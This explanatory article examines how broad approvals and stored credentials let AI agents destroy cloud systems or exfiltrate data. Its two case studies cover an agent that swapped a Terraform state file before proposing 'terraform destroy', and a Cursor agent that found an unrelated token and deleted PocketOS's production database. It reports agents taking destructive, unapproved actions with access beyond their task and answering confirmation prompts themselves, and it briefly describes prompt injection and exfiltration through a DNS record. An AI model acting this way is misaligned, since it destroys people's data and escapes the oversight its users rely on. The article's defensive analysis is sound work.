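# How one approval can let an AI agent destroy cloud systems or copy out a database

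## How one approval covers many actions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next call. Developers use agents to write and test software, and many also let them manage cloud systems. These are the servers, databases and file stores that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and controls by sending requests over the internet. A request can start a server, read a table of customer records or delete a database. The provider carries out a request if it comes with a credential, which is a token, key or role that the provider accepts as proof of authority. An agent with a credential can do whatever the credential permits, usually much faster than a person could.

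Companies use approvals, human acts that let an agent proceed, to limit this power. But an approval can cover anything from one action to thousands. Someone who agrees to a small piece of work may also have agreed, without noticing, to the destruction of production (the live system that customers use) or to exfiltration (the movement of data to a place where its owner did not mean it to go). Both have happened, sometimes through an agent's error with no attacker present and sometimes because an attacker steered the agent or ran it outright. In one case of error, an agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, including its backups, in nine seconds.

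### The agent loop

A model by itself only produces text, and a surrounding program turns the text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to run a program). If it produces a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to everything the model has received so far, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

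A chain is the sequence of tool calls that follows from one task or approval. It runs without a person's involvement unless the program pauses for their input. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of the coding agent GitHub Copilot from one week in June 2026 and found that the agent initiated 87% of the calls to the model. A turn runs from one user message to the agent's final answer. The median turn had 4 tool calls, the average was 7.6, and one in ten had about 21 or more. A session can include many turns. The median session had 13 tool calls, the average was 44, and a tenth of sessions had more than 111.

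A smaller public collection of sessions with Claude and Codex agents has a longer tail. *How much work does one coding session, and one request, contain?*, from the SyFI research group at the University of Washington, reports an average of 92 tool calls per session and a 99th percentile of 1,262. Both collections cover coding in general, so sequences of cloud administration actions may be longer or shorter.

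### How an agent acts on a cloud system

An agent's simplest route to a cloud system is the cloud provider's command-line tool. When a developer types a command, the tool reads a credential from a file on the developer's computer and sends it to the provider with the request. An agent that can run shell commands can run this tool with the same credential. It can also write the web request itself and insert any token it has found.

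The other common route is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) separates the host, the application that runs the agent, from the server, a program that offers it tools. A server may run on the user's own machine or on the internet, and it often holds its own credential. A database server, for instance, might log in to the database and offer the agent a tool for running queries. The host is responsible for consent and for the user's authorisation decisions. In the protocol's terms, the tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and call them without a person choosing them. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the form of the interaction to whoever builds the host.

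A protection that covers one tool may not cover another. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can access. Bolin explains that tools from MCP servers run outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

Whichever route the agent takes, the provider receives a request with a valid credential. It checks the credential's scope, which is the set of operations and resources the credential permits, but it usually receives no record of what the person approved in the host. The approval and the scope are set separately, often by different people at different times, and nothing forces them to match.

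### Five things a person may approve

The narrowest approval covers one call. In its manual mode Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, displays a shell command and waits. If the user picks "Yes", only that command runs, and Claude Code asks again before the next call that needs permission. But a single command can still have many effects. It can loop through a list of servers and delete each one, or start programs not named in the question. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approved package installation that then ran another script and wrote a file. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design, which ties an approval to the exact parameters of a call, an expiry time and a number of uses, so that even a changed recipient requires a new approval.

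Answering every permission request is tiresome, and most hosts offer some version of "always allow" for a session. How much an approval covers depends on which actions it includes and how long it lasts. Users of the code editor VS Code can approve a tool for a single use, the current session, the current project or all future use, according to VS Code's *Use tools in chat*. For shell commands, they can also approve the exact command, any command with the same beginning or all commands, according to VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development*. A rule that allows every command beginning with the name of a cloud provider's command-line tool would cover both listing the files in a store and deleting the store. A "session" approval does not always end with the session. In Anthropic's Claude Code, permission to edit files ends with the session, but if a user answers "don't ask again" for a shell command,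 the software saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Permission for all tools would cover 13 calls in a Copilot session of median length and more than 1,200 in each of the longest 1% of SyFI's sessions.

A person can also approve a whole task by stating a goal and letting the agent work without asking further questions. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic advises people to use only in isolated environments. In another mode, an automated classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The request is then the only human approval, and it covers every call the agent needs to reach the goal. Copilot's median turn had 4 calls, and SyFI's requests had 95 at the 99th percentile. This approval is less specific than allowing a named command for a session, because a user who asks an agent to remove unused servers leaves it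 to decide which servers are unused and how to remove them.

Installing a tool or trusting a folder affects actions further into the future, because the decision has no natural end. Once a user connects an MCP server, its tools are available in every later session until someone disconnects it, and the server can change its list of tools during a conversation. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* treats making a tool available and approving one use of it as separate decisions. This separation is weaker for project folders, which can contain their own permission rules. Claude Code applies the rules that allow actions once the user accepts a dialog about trusting the folder. The dialog lists these rules, but one click accepts them all for the whole repository.

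Many hosts require even less approval for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that an installed skill inherits all the privileges of the program that runs it, including access to the file where AWS's command-line tool keeps its credentials.

A stored credential is the broadest approval of all. A developer who saves a token on a laptop, or pastes one into the settings of an MCP server, approves an unlimited number of requests within its scope until the token expires or somebody revokes it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from the code-hosting service GitHub. A user asks an agent to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user has logged in with an older type of GitHub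 token that carries broad repository access, the agent can use about 40 tools. Sixteen of them can make changes in any repository the user can open.

Attackers can exploit access that an approval grants beyond what the task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of a malicious instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them.

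Cloud identities normally have more permissions than they need, and did before AI agents. One vendor's analysis, which Parkinson and colleagues also cite, found that identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. Conventional software mostly left the other 99% unused. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK* that agents undo the assumption that an identity, once checked and given fixed privileges, will keep to its defined business logic. An agent has no such fixed logic, because what it does next depends on what it has just read.

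An action in the cloud often depends on several of these approvals. A deletion might depend on a token issued last year, an MCP server added last month, a "don't ask again" chosen this morning and a request made ten minutes ago, and the user may remember only the request.

### Reach and blast radius

An agent can often affect more than the credential it was given covers, because it can use that credential to find others stored in files, settings and databases. An agent's reach is everything it can affect with the credentials it holds and those it can find by using them. The procedure for working out reach starts with the granted credentials and adds every credential the agent can read with them. It then repeats this step with the enlarged set until a round adds nothing new, which always happens because the number of credentials is finite.

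In a hypothetical company, a developer gives an AI agent one role for staging, the copy of the system where the company tests changes. The role can read the staging server's configuration, which contains a token for the company's hosting account, left over from an old deployment script. The token gives access to the settings of every service in the account, including production, and those settings contain the password to the production database. One table in that database holds a key to the file store where the backups are kept. The backups contain no further credentials, so the chain ends there. The developer approved work on staging, but the agent can now reach the hosting account, the customers' data and the backups.

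Parkinson and colleagues use the term "effective authority" for much the same quantity, which covers every operation an agent can bring about on any resource, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. An agent with permission to create new keys or take on another role gains those credentials just as if it had read them in a file. Anything an agent has read also stays in its working text after it loses the access that revealed it, so revoking the staging role in the example would not take back the database password.

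Security engineers use "blast radius" to mean the part of an organisation's systems and data that one wrong action or chain of actions can damage or expose. It can't extend beyond the agent's reach, but it can be much smaller, for instance if the only production credential within reach is read-only, though that is still enough for exfiltration. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), an evaluation of AI systems for cloud security, treats calculating the blast radius as a walk through a graph, since reach passes from one resource to the next, and warns that underestimates are the more dangerous errors. If the calculation misses one token, it also misses everything reached through that token. Few organisations can be sure they have found every stray credential, so it seems safest to treat any calculated reach as a minimum.

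### How small risks add up over a chain

Suppose that each tool call has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm and that the calls are independent of one another. The chance that one call does no harm is 0.999. The chance that 500 calls in a row do none is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, so the chance of at least one seriously harmful call is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39, or about 39%.

The 0.1% is an assumption for the sake of arithmetic, and nobody has measured such a rate for cloud work in general. The lengths are realistic, though:

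| Tool calls | Where a chain of this length occurs | Chance of at least one harmful call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Median Copilot turn (Liu and colleagues) | 0.4% |
| 44 | Average Copilot session (Liu and colleagues) | 4% |
| 111 | 90th percentile of Copilot sessions (Liu and colleagues) | 11% |
| 500 | The example above | 39% |
| 1,262 | 99th percentile of sessions (SyFI) | 72% |

For the risk of harm over a 500-call chain to stay at 1%, the chance of harm per call would have to be about one in 50,000. An agent that looks very reliable on a single call can still be too risky over a long session.

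Some calls are riskier than others, but this has little effect on the total risk. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of actions appear irreversible, which would be 4 calls in 500. The estimate comes from a sample of nearly a million tool calls, classified by Anthropic's own model. If those 4 calls carried all the risk, at 12.5% each, the chance of at least one harmful call would be 41% instead of 39%.

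Treating the calls as independent is the bigger simplification. An agent that mistakes production for staging early in a chain will probably keep making that mistake, and each later deletion follows from it. Harmful calls are then concentrated in fewer chains, with more damage in each. Even with the rate still at 0.1% per call, the chance that a 500-call chain contains any harm could differ widely from 39%. It could be as low as 0.1%, if every call in an affected chain were harmful, or as high as 50%, if no chain contained more than one harmful call.

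There is some evidence that an agent's tool calls influence one another. Liu and colleagues found that tools failed in 9% of Copilot turns and that the failures set off loops of retries. An agent trying to get around an obstacle is plausibly more dangerous than one whose calls are succeeding, but the Copilot data don't measure harm.

Some harm comes only from a combination of calls. *AGATE*, a paper by Zhang and colleagues, describes an agent that reads a "deployment check" value from a file and copies it into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address system. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's credential, and an outsider can read the record. Scoring the risk of each call separately would miss this. A model that treats harmful calls as accidents with a fixed rate also fails when an attacker plants instructions, because the attacker is trying to cause a harmful call.

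### The response clock

The loss from a harmful action depends on how fast the damage happens and how long people take to detect it, decide what to do and stop it. An agent that copies out data at 50 MB per second sends 30 GB in ten minutes. If the company stops it after two minutes, only 6 GB gets out and the other 24 GB stays private. A faster response helps only if it comes before the copying finishes. At the same rate, a 2 GB database is copied in 40 seconds, so a two-minute response saves none of it.

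People have less time to stop a harmful action than the length of an agent's session might suggest. In the traces behind SyFI's *TraceLab* (2026), a model step takes about 13 seconds on average and a tool call about 18. At that pace, a chain of 500 calls lasts more than four hours, but a person may get only half a minute's warning of the harmful call, or none. Most turns are also short. The median was 63 seconds for Copilot and about 45 seconds for Claude Code, according to Anthropic, so the agent has often finished before anyone would have opened an alert. By January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns, one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes, which gives someone who is watching a real chance to step in.

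Stopping an agent also takes time, and a stop button may not stop everything the agent is doing. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested widely used software frameworks for building agents and found that cancelling a run, or letting it time out, does not always halt work already under way. Revoking the agent's credential is more reliable, but only if the agent is using that credential. In the invented company above, an operator who revoked the staging role would still leave the agent with the hosting token and the database password.

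A single irreversible deletion gives a team no time to step in, so a fast response saves no more data than a slow one, and only prevention or recovery helps. Prevention has to act before the call runs, through a credential that cannot delete, an automated check that refuses the call, or a person who reads the approval request and rejects it. Approving calls one at a time helps here because it is the only one of the five kinds of approval that puts a human decision immediately before each action. Recovery depends on a surviving copy, either because the provider uses soft delete, which keeps deleted data for a set period in which the customer can restore them, or because the backups are outside the agent's reach.

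## DataTalks.Club: a cleanup that destroyed the production site

On the night of 26 February 2026, the software engineer Alexey Grigorev wanted to remove some duplicate cloud resources. His AI agent proposed a delete command that looked sensible, and he let it run. The command destroyed the production system of DataTalks.Club, the online teaching community he founded, along with the backups he was counting on. Earlier that evening, the same command would have removed only the duplicates. There was no attacker, and Grigorev knew the tool well enough to teach it.

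### How Terraform decides what to delete

The tool was Terraform, made by HashiCorp, which lets developers describe a cloud system in text files instead of setting up each part by hand. The description, called the configuration, lists what should exist, such as a network, servers and a database. A separate state file records what Terraform has already created and matches each entry in the configuration to a real object. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the state file links a server called "foo" in the configuration to the machine with the ID i-abcd1234.

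HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes three basic commands. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with what exists and prints the changes needed, without making them. `terraform apply` prints a new plan, asks the user to confirm it and carries it out. `terraform destroy` also asks for confirmation, then deletes everything that Terraform manages from the current folder, using the state file to find it. Adding the `-auto-approve` option skips the confirmation, and HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* notes that this includes confirmation of deletions.

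If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to build everything again, as if nothing existed. If the file describes a different system from the one the user means to delete, `terraform destroy` deletes the system in the file. By default, the state file is in the folder where the user runs Terraform, so replacing that one file can change what a command acts on. HashiCorp recommends that teams keep the state file in shared remote storage.

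### From a new website to a deleted one

Grigorev was moving the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He already used Terraform to manage the DataTalks.Club platform, where students submit their coursework, and decided to add the new site to the same setup. According to his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. His agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate. He overruled it, so changes to the unfinished website and the live platform went through the same files.

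At about 10 PM Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. He expected five or six new resources, but the plan had about a hundred, he recalled in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He was using the mode that skips permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan while he wondered about the number. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. Terraform had no record of the existing system because he had recently changed computers and the state file was still on the old one. He had assumed it was in S3, Amazon's file storage service. By the time he cancelled the command, Terraform had created duplicates of some existing resources.

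He told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to work out which resources were new and delete only those. In the interview he said he had also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While it worked, he went to his old computer, packed the Terraform folder into an archive and copied it across. He thought the cleanup was over by then, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the originals.

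While the cleanup was still going on, the agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, which replaced the state file there with the one from the old computer. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then gave up on deleting the remaining resources one at a time and proposed `terraform destroy`, which it described as "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates.

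When the command finished, at around 11 PM, the course platform would not load. Grigorev opened AWS's control panel and found that the database, network, servers and load balancers (which spread visitors across servers) were all gone.

### Why seeing the command did not help

The effect of `terraform destroy` changed twice in about an hour, although its wording stayed the same:

| Point in the evening | State file in the folder | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
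|---|---|---|
| Before the first `terraform apply` | None | Nothing |
| After Grigorev stopped it | A record of the new duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | A record of the production system | The production system |

Grigorev let the command run because he believed the second row still applied. The restored state file was older than the duplicate resources and presumably didn't list them, so the command could not even have deleted its intended targets. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* calls the state file "outdated", but its record of production was accurate enough for Terraform to find and delete the production resources.

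More permission prompts might not have prevented this. A prompt for `terraform destroy` would have shown Grigorev only the command, which he saw anyway and thought reasonable. Tying his approval to the exact parameters of the call, as the stricter design in *AGATE* does, would not have helped either, because the parameters never changed. A prompt before the agent unpacked the archive could have been more useful because it might have let him see where the files were going, though he would still have had to realise why that mattered.

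Grigorev needed a list of the objects that the command would delete. The command `terraform plan -destroy` prints one without deleting anything, according to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*. A user can also save a plan to a file, inspect it and have Terraform carry out exactly those changes, even if the configuration has changed in the meantime. Terraform normally shows a list when it asks for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline describes the destructive command as "auto-approve", so Terraform would not have waited for an answer. He would probably have noticed a list of the whole production system, since the length of the first plan had made him stop the agent an hour earlier.

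Even the normal confirmation only helps if a person answers it. In the Hacker News discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a former AWS employee wrote that agents can answer confirmation prompts themselves, and may do so if they conclude that the user wants them to.

### The missing backups

Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS made a backup of the database every night at 2 AM. But he couldn't find any backups in the control panel. The event log had an entry for the latest one, but clicking it didn't lead to a backup. According to a commenter in another Hacker News thread, copied on the site frontpage, the agent reported that it had found no snapshots (saved copies of the database) and that the database was "completely lost".

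Users who delete a database on AWS can choose whether to keep its automated backups, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. Manual snapshots are kept either way. When Terraform deletes a database, it also deletes the automated backups by default, according to GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*. Grigorev had not expected the backups to disappear with the database. AWS support confirmed that the deletion request covered everything.

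To get a quick answer from AWS support, he had to upgrade his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. Support replied within about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account. After a call of 40 to 60 minutes, they passed the case to an internal team, and the snapshot appeared in his account about 24 hours after the deletion. He had already rebuilt other parts of the system with Terraform, and he then recreated the database from the snapshot. One table, which held course answers, had 1,943,200 rows.

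The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. While he waited, Grigorev planned how to continue the course that was running, but data from older courses would have been lost permanently. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, reports the data as lost and doesn't mention the recovery.

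It is hard to tell how lucky Grigorev was. AWS tells customers in its documentation to contact support immediately after an accidental deletion, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. The former employee in dsr12's thread wrote that AWS had almost never been able to recover data that customers had deleted, and compared Grigorev's result to winning the lottery. The same person later suggested that support had instead simply found a final snapshot, which AWS takes by default when a customer deletes a database. Grigorev doesn't say in his account which kind of snapshot it was.

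### What Grigorev changed

He began adding safeguards while he was still waiting for the database:

- He moved the state file to S3, so that Terraform has the same record on every computer. With this in place on 26 February, the first plan would have contained only the few resources that the new site needed.
- He turned on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS. It is still possible to switch it off from the command line, but that takes a separate step.
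- He created backups in S3 that Terraform does not manage, and turned on versioning, which keeps earlier copies of files after someone deletes them.
- He automated a nightly test of the backups. A script builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query on it and then stops it, so that a recent copy is always ready to start. It also removes the previous day's copy.
- He withdrew Claude Code's permission to run commands or write files in his Terraform work. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

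He later gave the new site its own Terraform project, as the agent had originally recommended. He kept both projects in one AWS account and decided against a formal approval pipeline, which he considered excessive for someone working alone. He told Rootly that an agent should not have any access to a production database, but that he accepts this risk himself. Most of his changes make a mistaken deletion less likely or easier to recover from, but withdrawing the agent's permissions puts a person back in charge of running each command.

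### Operator error, or a missing check?

Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault, and he said in the interview that he did not blame Claude. Many commentators agreed with him. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* criticised him for giving the agent wide permissions and not restricting what it could do in production. A commenter in dsr12's thread argued that plan and apply are separate steps so that the plan can be checked before anything happens, whoever types the commands. If Grigorev had followed the agent's advice to create a separate project, its state file would have covered only the new site, and he would have had little reason to bring the production file into that folder.

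People have done similar damage without an agent. *Accidentally destroyed prod RDS via mis-configured Terraform*, a 2025 post on the question-and-answer site AWS re:Post, doesn't mention AI. The user describes running `terraform apply` with the `-auto-approve` option, which an earlier developer had put into every deployment script. Development, staging and production all shared one state file. The plan contained two deletions, one of them the production database, and Terraform carried it out without a confirmation prompt. Automated backups were off, and the only snapshot was four months old.

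But Grigorev also blamed the way he had used the agent. He wrote that by treating `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` as commands he could delegate, he had removed "the last safety layer". In the interview he said that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into the working folder and then run `terraform destroy`, because he knows exactly what that does. This seems right, since someone doing both steps personally would have known what the file contained and where it was. Grigorev knew what was in the archive but not that the agent had replaced the current state file with its contents.

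The agent had more of the relevant information than Grigorev did. It had unpacked the archive and, if he remembers correctly, had instructions to leave production alone and to show him a list before deleting anything. Nothing in his account suggests that it listed the targets of `terraform destroy` or warned him that the state file had changed. That is a serious error, even though a person gave it the opportunity. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Fortune published Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (2026).

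Grigorev accepts that the deletion was "operator error", and that is a fair judgement of responsibility, but it doesn't adequately explain what happened. He had caught the first bad plan, and he missed the second problem only because the agent changed a file while he was busy elsewhere. The re:Post case suggests that any automation that stops people reading the plan is dangerous. An agent adds a further risk because it can both choose the destructive command and change what that command will act on.

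Commenters disagreed about how much of this problem closer attention would solve. One doubted that anyone checks an agent's every step as carefully as their own work. Another claimed to do so by giving the agent specific instructions, working in small pieces and reviewing each one. Grigorev does not want to go back to working without AI, which he says saves him a lot of time, but reading every plan himself presumably takes up some of the time he saves.

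## PocketOS: a database and its backups deleted in one call

Two months after Grigorev let his agent run `terraform destroy`, another AI agent deleted a production database with a command that nobody had approved. The database belonged to PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms and other rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company had Cursor, a coding agent, working in its staging environment with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent sent one request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, which deleted the live database and its backups. Railway recovered the data about two days later. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote his widely quoted first post before the recovery, when he believed three months of records were gone.

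### From a staging task to a production deletion

According to Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was working on a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch in staging. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's name for the storage attached to a service. It needed a credential to do this, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool.

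The agent then used curl, a standard program for sending web requests, to contact Railway's API (the interface through which programs control the service). The request contained the token, an operation named `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and that no confirmation request appeared first (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*).

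A person had approved the staging task, and Crane had at some point created the token and kept it. Neither approval concerned deleting a database, but together they were enough for the deletion to go through. Cursor must also have let the agent run the shell command, but Crane's post doesn't describe the permission settings, so it isn't clear whether someone had turned off the prompts for such commands. Unlike Grigorev, Crane apparently had no chance to question the command, because he learned of it only after it had run.

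PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, car rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, a payment company. Some of his newest customers were missing from the restored database, though Stripe was still billing them.

### What the token could do

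Crane and Railway disagree about how much a customer could have limited the token's access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited power. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens had four levels of access and this one had the broadest.

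Crane was wrong about environments but right about operations. Railway's *Public API Reference*, as it stood in January 2026, already described project tokens that work in only one environment of one project. However, a customer could not create a token that managed domains and did nothing else. The four tokens that PocketOS might have had on disk would have differed as follows:

| Token | What it can reach | Could it delete the production volume? |
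|---|---|---|
| Account token (the kind the agent found) | Everything the user can access | Yes |
| Workspace token | Everything in one team's workspace | Yes, if production is in that workspace |
| Project token for production | One project's production environment | Yes |
| Project token for staging | One project's staging environment | No |

If Crane needed the token for the live service's domains, the narrowest one that would have worked was probably a project token for production. The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, points out that such a token can also delete production volumes. A narrower token would have protected any other projects PocketOS had, but perhaps not this database.

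The choice was also easy to miss. The Daily WTF's writer went through the steps to create a token and found none for setting its permissions, because the scope depends on which settings page the user starts from. Abdelwahab accepted part of the blame, writing that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Narrow tokens didn't always work, either. In *GraphQL API Authentication Error*, a thread on Railway's support forum, timolegros wanted the most restrictive token available but had to use an account token to get a request through.

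Railway has not yet limited which operations these tokens allow. In December 2026, Railway's *Public API* listed the same account, workspace and project tokens, which differ only in how much of a customer's system they cover. Applications that request access through a browser login can receive finer permissions, such as view-only access to selected projects. Railway now instructs AI agents to "choose the narrowest token that does the job".

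### Why the dashboard had an undo and the API did not

Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to restore it with one click. Railway introduced this grace period in August 2025 (*Changelog #0252*, 2025). Before then, deleting a volume was final.

Abdelwahab explains how this works in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. A deletion in the dashboard starts as a staged change, which has no effect until the user deploys it. Before carrying out a destructive change, Railway checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second login factor if they have set one up. It then marks the volume for deletion, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours. If somebody cancels, it restores the volume. Otherwise it erases the data.

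The code in that post skips the grace period and deletes a volume at once if the request doesn't call for a delay, or if there is no user or staged change on record. A direct `volumeDelete` request has no staged change behind it, which may be why the deletion was immediate. Abdelwahab gives a broader reason in the later post about PocketOS. Customers' deployment scripts had always relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request immediately, and Railway had kept it that way. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said the request had used a "legacy endpoint" without the delay, in a statement quoted in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

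Railway's staff already knew that the API and the dashboard handled volume deletion differently. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer had two conflicting volumes attached to one database service, tried to remove one with `volumeDelete`, and mistakenly deleted the one that held the production data. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so this looks like a human mistake.

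Railway's strongest protection therefore covered the route where a person was already looking at a screen, but not the one that scripts and agents mostly used.

### Whether the backups survived

Crane wrote that Railway stores a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deletes its backups. He cited a line in Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". In Abdelwahab's milder account, the request set off a chain of deletions in Railway's records that made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of customers' data at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any backups.

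It is hard to tell from this whether PocketOS's own backups still existed. Railway's *Backups* describes them as copy-on-write, so a backup shares unchanged data with the volume instead of duplicating it. According to the earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab, the last step of a deletion erases the volume with a recursive command, which would normally remove such backups too. If the agent's request reached that step, the backups were gone and Railway must have used a disaster backup. If the request only removed the records that pointed to the backups, they still existed but were hidden. In the statement, Cooper mentions both kinds of backup but doesn't specify which one Railway restored.

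Other customers had not heard about the disaster backups. In the spring of 2026, grygoriiperkhun9075 asked for a copy of lost files in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026). A Railway employee explained the 48-hour window and said that beyond it, "we do not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes". The employee may not have known about the disaster backups, or Railway may have reserved them for its own failures. Either way, Crane was wrong that the data was lost for good, but he was right that a customer in his position had no dependable way to recover it.

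Crane got the data back through Railway's chief executive, Cooper. He had alerted Cooper and Abdelwahab on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and by his account Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Cooper then contacted him directly and "got our data restored within 30 minutes", Crane told his followers. Cooper confirmed this to ABC News, according to 6abc.

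PocketOS spent two days without its data, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Those 30 minutes were a small part of that time, and most of the delay seems to have come before the restoration began. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Crane had earlier said he was appalled by Railway's response, but in a 27 April post reproduced in the same article, he wrote that he had always loved its service and wanted to help improve it.

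### What Railway changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that volume deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour soft delete as those in the dashboard. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delays deleting the backups. If these changes had been in place on 24 April, Crane could probably have restored the volume himself that afternoon, since he noticed the loss within minutes.

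The new delay works in practice, though at least one customer mistook it for a fault. In August, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API confirmed each deletion but the volumes stayed on the list. Railway had queued them to be erased 48 hours later, but the confirmation didn't mention this, so the customer kept repeating the command. An agent could easily make the same mistake and might then look for a more forceful way to delete the volume.

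Wiping a volume, which erases its contents without deleting the volume itself, is still dangerous because the grace period covers only deletion. A Railway employee explained this to muckenhammer-create (2026) in May, in *Production Data Loss*. In December the documentation still included the warning about backups that Crane had quoted. Customers who want more protection can use the newer feature described in Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery*, which continuously copies a database's changes to a separate storage bucket.

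Railway also wants agents to stop using the raw API. It offers an MCP server, which users connect to by logging in through a browser and choosing which projects to share. Because the tokens are short-lived and the set of tools is fixed, Abdelwahab writes that "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is too strong, because an agent connected this way may still be able to search the user's disk, find an old account token and send a request with curl, as the agent at PocketOS did.

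Staged changes are a more convincing safeguard. Railway's own dashboard agent has to leave destructive changes for the user to review. In May a customer complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that this agent had erased a volume while investigating a crash. An automated reply pointed out that the customer's own screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded". The agent had proposed replacing the volume, but Railway had never applied the change.

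### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The answer, which appeared in much of the news coverage, reads like a confession. "I violated every principle I was given," the agent wrote, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It added that it had guessed instead of checking, taken a destructive action without being asked and not understood what it was doing. Crane treated this as testimony, with the agent "on the record, in writing".

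The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model writes text that is likely to follow from what it has received so far. Here, that included the delete command, the project's rules and a question from an unhappy user, so a list of broken rules was a natural continuation. The Daily WTF makes this argument and claims that a model would confess to killing John F. Kennedy if asked the right questions. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributes the confession's tone to "obsequious" models.

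A log of the session could still confirm parts of the answer, such as whether anyone had asked for a deletion or whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The agent's supposed assumptions are harder to check. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which is at least technically plausible. In Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, a "volume instance" is a volume in a specific environment, which suggests that one volume can exist in both staging and production. The agent's request gave the volume's ID but no environment, so if the agent had found that ID while working in staging, it could have deleted the production data without meaning to. But a model that knew the result could produce the same explanation even if it had made no such assumption at the time.

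In its answer, the agent also stretched the rule it supposedly broke. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, which developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user explicitly requests them. The quoted text didn't mention cloud storage, but the agent applied it to the cloud volume by calling the deletion "far worse than a force push", a git command that can overwrite other people's work. A sensible engineer would have understood the rule the same way.

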